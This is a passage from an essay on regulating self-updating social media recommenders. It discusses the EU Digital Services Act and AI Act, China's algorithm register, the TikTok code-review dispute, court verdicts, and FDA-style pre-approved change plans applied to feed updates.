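Better measurement still wouldn't make a company act. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about fraudulent advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a risk that Meta had identified and that "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual reports. The finding concerns advertisements, not recommended posts. If it is correct, annual reporting recorded a known problem for several years without leading to a remedy, much as internal memos did at Facebook.

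### The EU AI Act mostly covers other systems

Some provisions of the EU's AI Act fit self-updating systems more closely. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act calls this influence a feedback loop, and the runaway feed of A and B videos is a simple example.

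Social media recommenders are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as hiring, credit and policing. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of very large platforms, but the final law left them out. The list does include systems intended to influence how people vote. A general feed is unlikely to qualify, even if it shifts political opinions, because influencing votes is not its intended purpose. The list also includes systems that target job adverts, so the same ranking method could be high-risk when it selects job adverts but not when it selects videos.

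A separate ban on manipulative techniques could apply to a feed, but only in cases of significant harm. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

Extending Article 14 to feeds would therefore be a real change, but I would not expect too much from it.

Green's review of oversight policies found little evidence that a nominal overseer prevents harm. Even a person with the power to stop the system needs some measure of drift to know when to stop it.

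### China's register of algorithms

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies to review their models, data and results regularly, and forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and select or delete the labels that a system uses to describe them. The provisions also encourage companies to break up runs of similar content, as TikTok's dispersion is meant to do.

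Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities within ten working days of starting. If the filed details change, the company has ten working days to update them. Since the filing describes an algorithm's type, purpose and general operation, routine retraining would rarely alter it. When a change does require an update, the changed system may run for two weeks before the company reports it.

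There is some evidence that the authorities have enforced the rules. The internet regulator published its first list of 30 registered algorithms in August 2022. In November 2024 it and three other agencies began a campaign against several problems, including feeds that trap people in narrow interests. Companies had to inspect their own systems first, and officials then checked the results. None of this shows that feeds became more varied, which would require measurements from before and after the campaign. Fines under the provisions are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the authorities can also make a service suspend updates to its content.

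The Chinese rules also require recommenders to promote what the state considers "mainstream" values. The state may therefore have more control over a feed's goals than any Western regulator does, while users have little say in them. This is a serious objection to giving any government broad power over ranking.

### Two billion lines of code

The US government considered inspecting TikTok's code and decided that an inspection wouldn't work. TikTok had offered to let the software company Oracle review its source code for signs of Chinese interference. In 2024 the Justice Department told a federal appeals court that the code ran to about two billion lines, that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years, and that ByteDance kept changing the code. Some of what reviewers had approved would therefore be out of date before they finished. The court upheld the law that required ByteDance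 to sell TikTok or face a ban. The Supreme Court also upheld it in January 2025, although it relied on the government's concerns about data collection.

Most of an app's code has nothing to do with ranking, so reviewers could concentrate on the part that does, which weakens the argument about size. The argument about change is stronger, because even a complete review would miss drift caused by retraining, as with X's published code.

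American officials thought two billion lines of code were too many to check, while a European official said the exact algorithm was unnecessary. They were looking for different things. Tests on a feed can show that it repeats harmful themes, regardless of who caused this. But the American government was worried about a hidden instruction that someone might activate during a future crisis, which such tests can't rule out.

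Since January 2026, a joint venture in which ByteDance holds just under 20% has been responsible for TikTok's US recommender. The venture retrains, tests and updates the recommender on American users' data, and Oracle, the venture's security partner, hosts it in Oracle's US cloud. This changes who controls the updates and gives Oracle a continuing role, which is better than a single inspection. But the arrangement was designed to prevent foreign interference, and the announced terms don't limit how far the feed may drift for ordinary commercial reasons. Even when retrained on American data, the recommender still learns from behavior that its own recommendations influence.

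### What a verdict requires of the next update

The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube awarded money for past harm but did not order the companies to change any feature or disclose future updates. The plaintiff had used the platforms since childhood, so the models that selected many of her videos had disappeared years before the verdict.

A verdict can still influence a company's later decisions. If the company keeps a feature after a jury has found it negligent, the next plaintiff can more easily argue that the company knew of the danger. This pressure works best on visible features such as autoplay, which people proposed and approved. A plaintiff would find it much harder to show which of several thousand weight updates harmed her, or that anyone should have stopped it.

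Settlements and binding commitments can include continuing duties. Meta's settlement with the states added child-safety measures, and TikTok has settled a case in Alabama, although European officials told Martin that the Alabama agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case. The Commission's list of cases shows that when it accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress in June 2025, it provided for a monitoring trustee, an outside party who checks whether a company keeps its promises. A trustee for a feed could follow its updates for years if the commitments included something measurable.

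### Approving changes before they happen

American regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem. A manufacturer normally needs new permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for AI software that improves with retraining. Since December 2022, US law has therefore allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

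According to the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Suppose software that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays has a plan to retrain on images from new hospitals. Each new version must find at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test images (an invented threshold) before it can go into use. A version meant to detect a different disease would need a new application, whatever its score. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that a developer planned and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

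A plan for a feed might look like this:

| Type of change | Condition |
|---|---|
| New model weights | Automatic release, with repeated exposure and survey results within set limits |
| Small changes to scoring weights | Automatic release within a range around the approved values |
| New reward or guardrail | A person's approval and a fresh risk assessment |
| New purpose, such as recommending to children | A new application |

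Approving the limits in advance would solve much of the timing problem, because the regulator would not have to review every version. But a recommender lacks several things that make the medical plan work.

A recommender system has no agreed purpose. The FDA approves a medical device for a stated use, such as detecting pneumonia, and doctors broadly agree on what success means. For similar oversight, a video service would have to commit to a goal that others could check, such as a certain share of users being glad they spent time on it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that people who all want a better feed may still disagree about which results matter most.

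Test results for a recommender system also arrive late. X-ray software can be tested on images for which doctors already know the diagnosis, but users' regret about an evening of videos may take weeks to appear in surveys. A plan for overseeing updates would have to let new weights go live before this evidence existed and require the company to return to an earlier version if the results were bad. The company would need to keep dated copies of its models and enough data to rerun the tests.

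The limits would have to apply to the total change from the originally approved values. If a plan instead let a company raise a scoring weight by 10% from its last value each time, seven changes would nearly double it (1.1⁷ = 1.95). The company and the regulator would also have to choose the right quantity to limit. By the figures in the thread on X's code, the penalty for "not interested" rose by 29% between August and December 2026, but its ratio to the weight for a like fell by 9%. A 10% limit on the penalty would have triggered a review, but a 10% limit on the ratio would not have.

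Finally, somebody would need the power to refuse a plan. The DSA gives the Commission no general power to license a feed before its launch, but a platform could include such a plan in its risk assessment, and auditors could check whether the platform had followed it. In the United States, a licence would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts as expression. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond solely to how users behave, and a self-updating recommender is close to being such a feed.

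Advance approval carries risks even where the law would permit it. A government could use its power over plans to favour its own views, though limiting a plan to a few harms that are well supported by evidence, such as the repetition of self-harm videos to teenagers, would reduce that risk. Even under a limited plan, a company might optimise for the approved measures and neglect the rest, so regulators would have to revise the measures from time to time.

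To detect slow drift, a plan would probably have to keep some users on an older version as a comparison group, but this can deprive them of protection. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to the review, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A plan could withhold ordinary ranking updates from the comparison group but require the company to give everyone a safety measure as soon as there is good evidence that it works.
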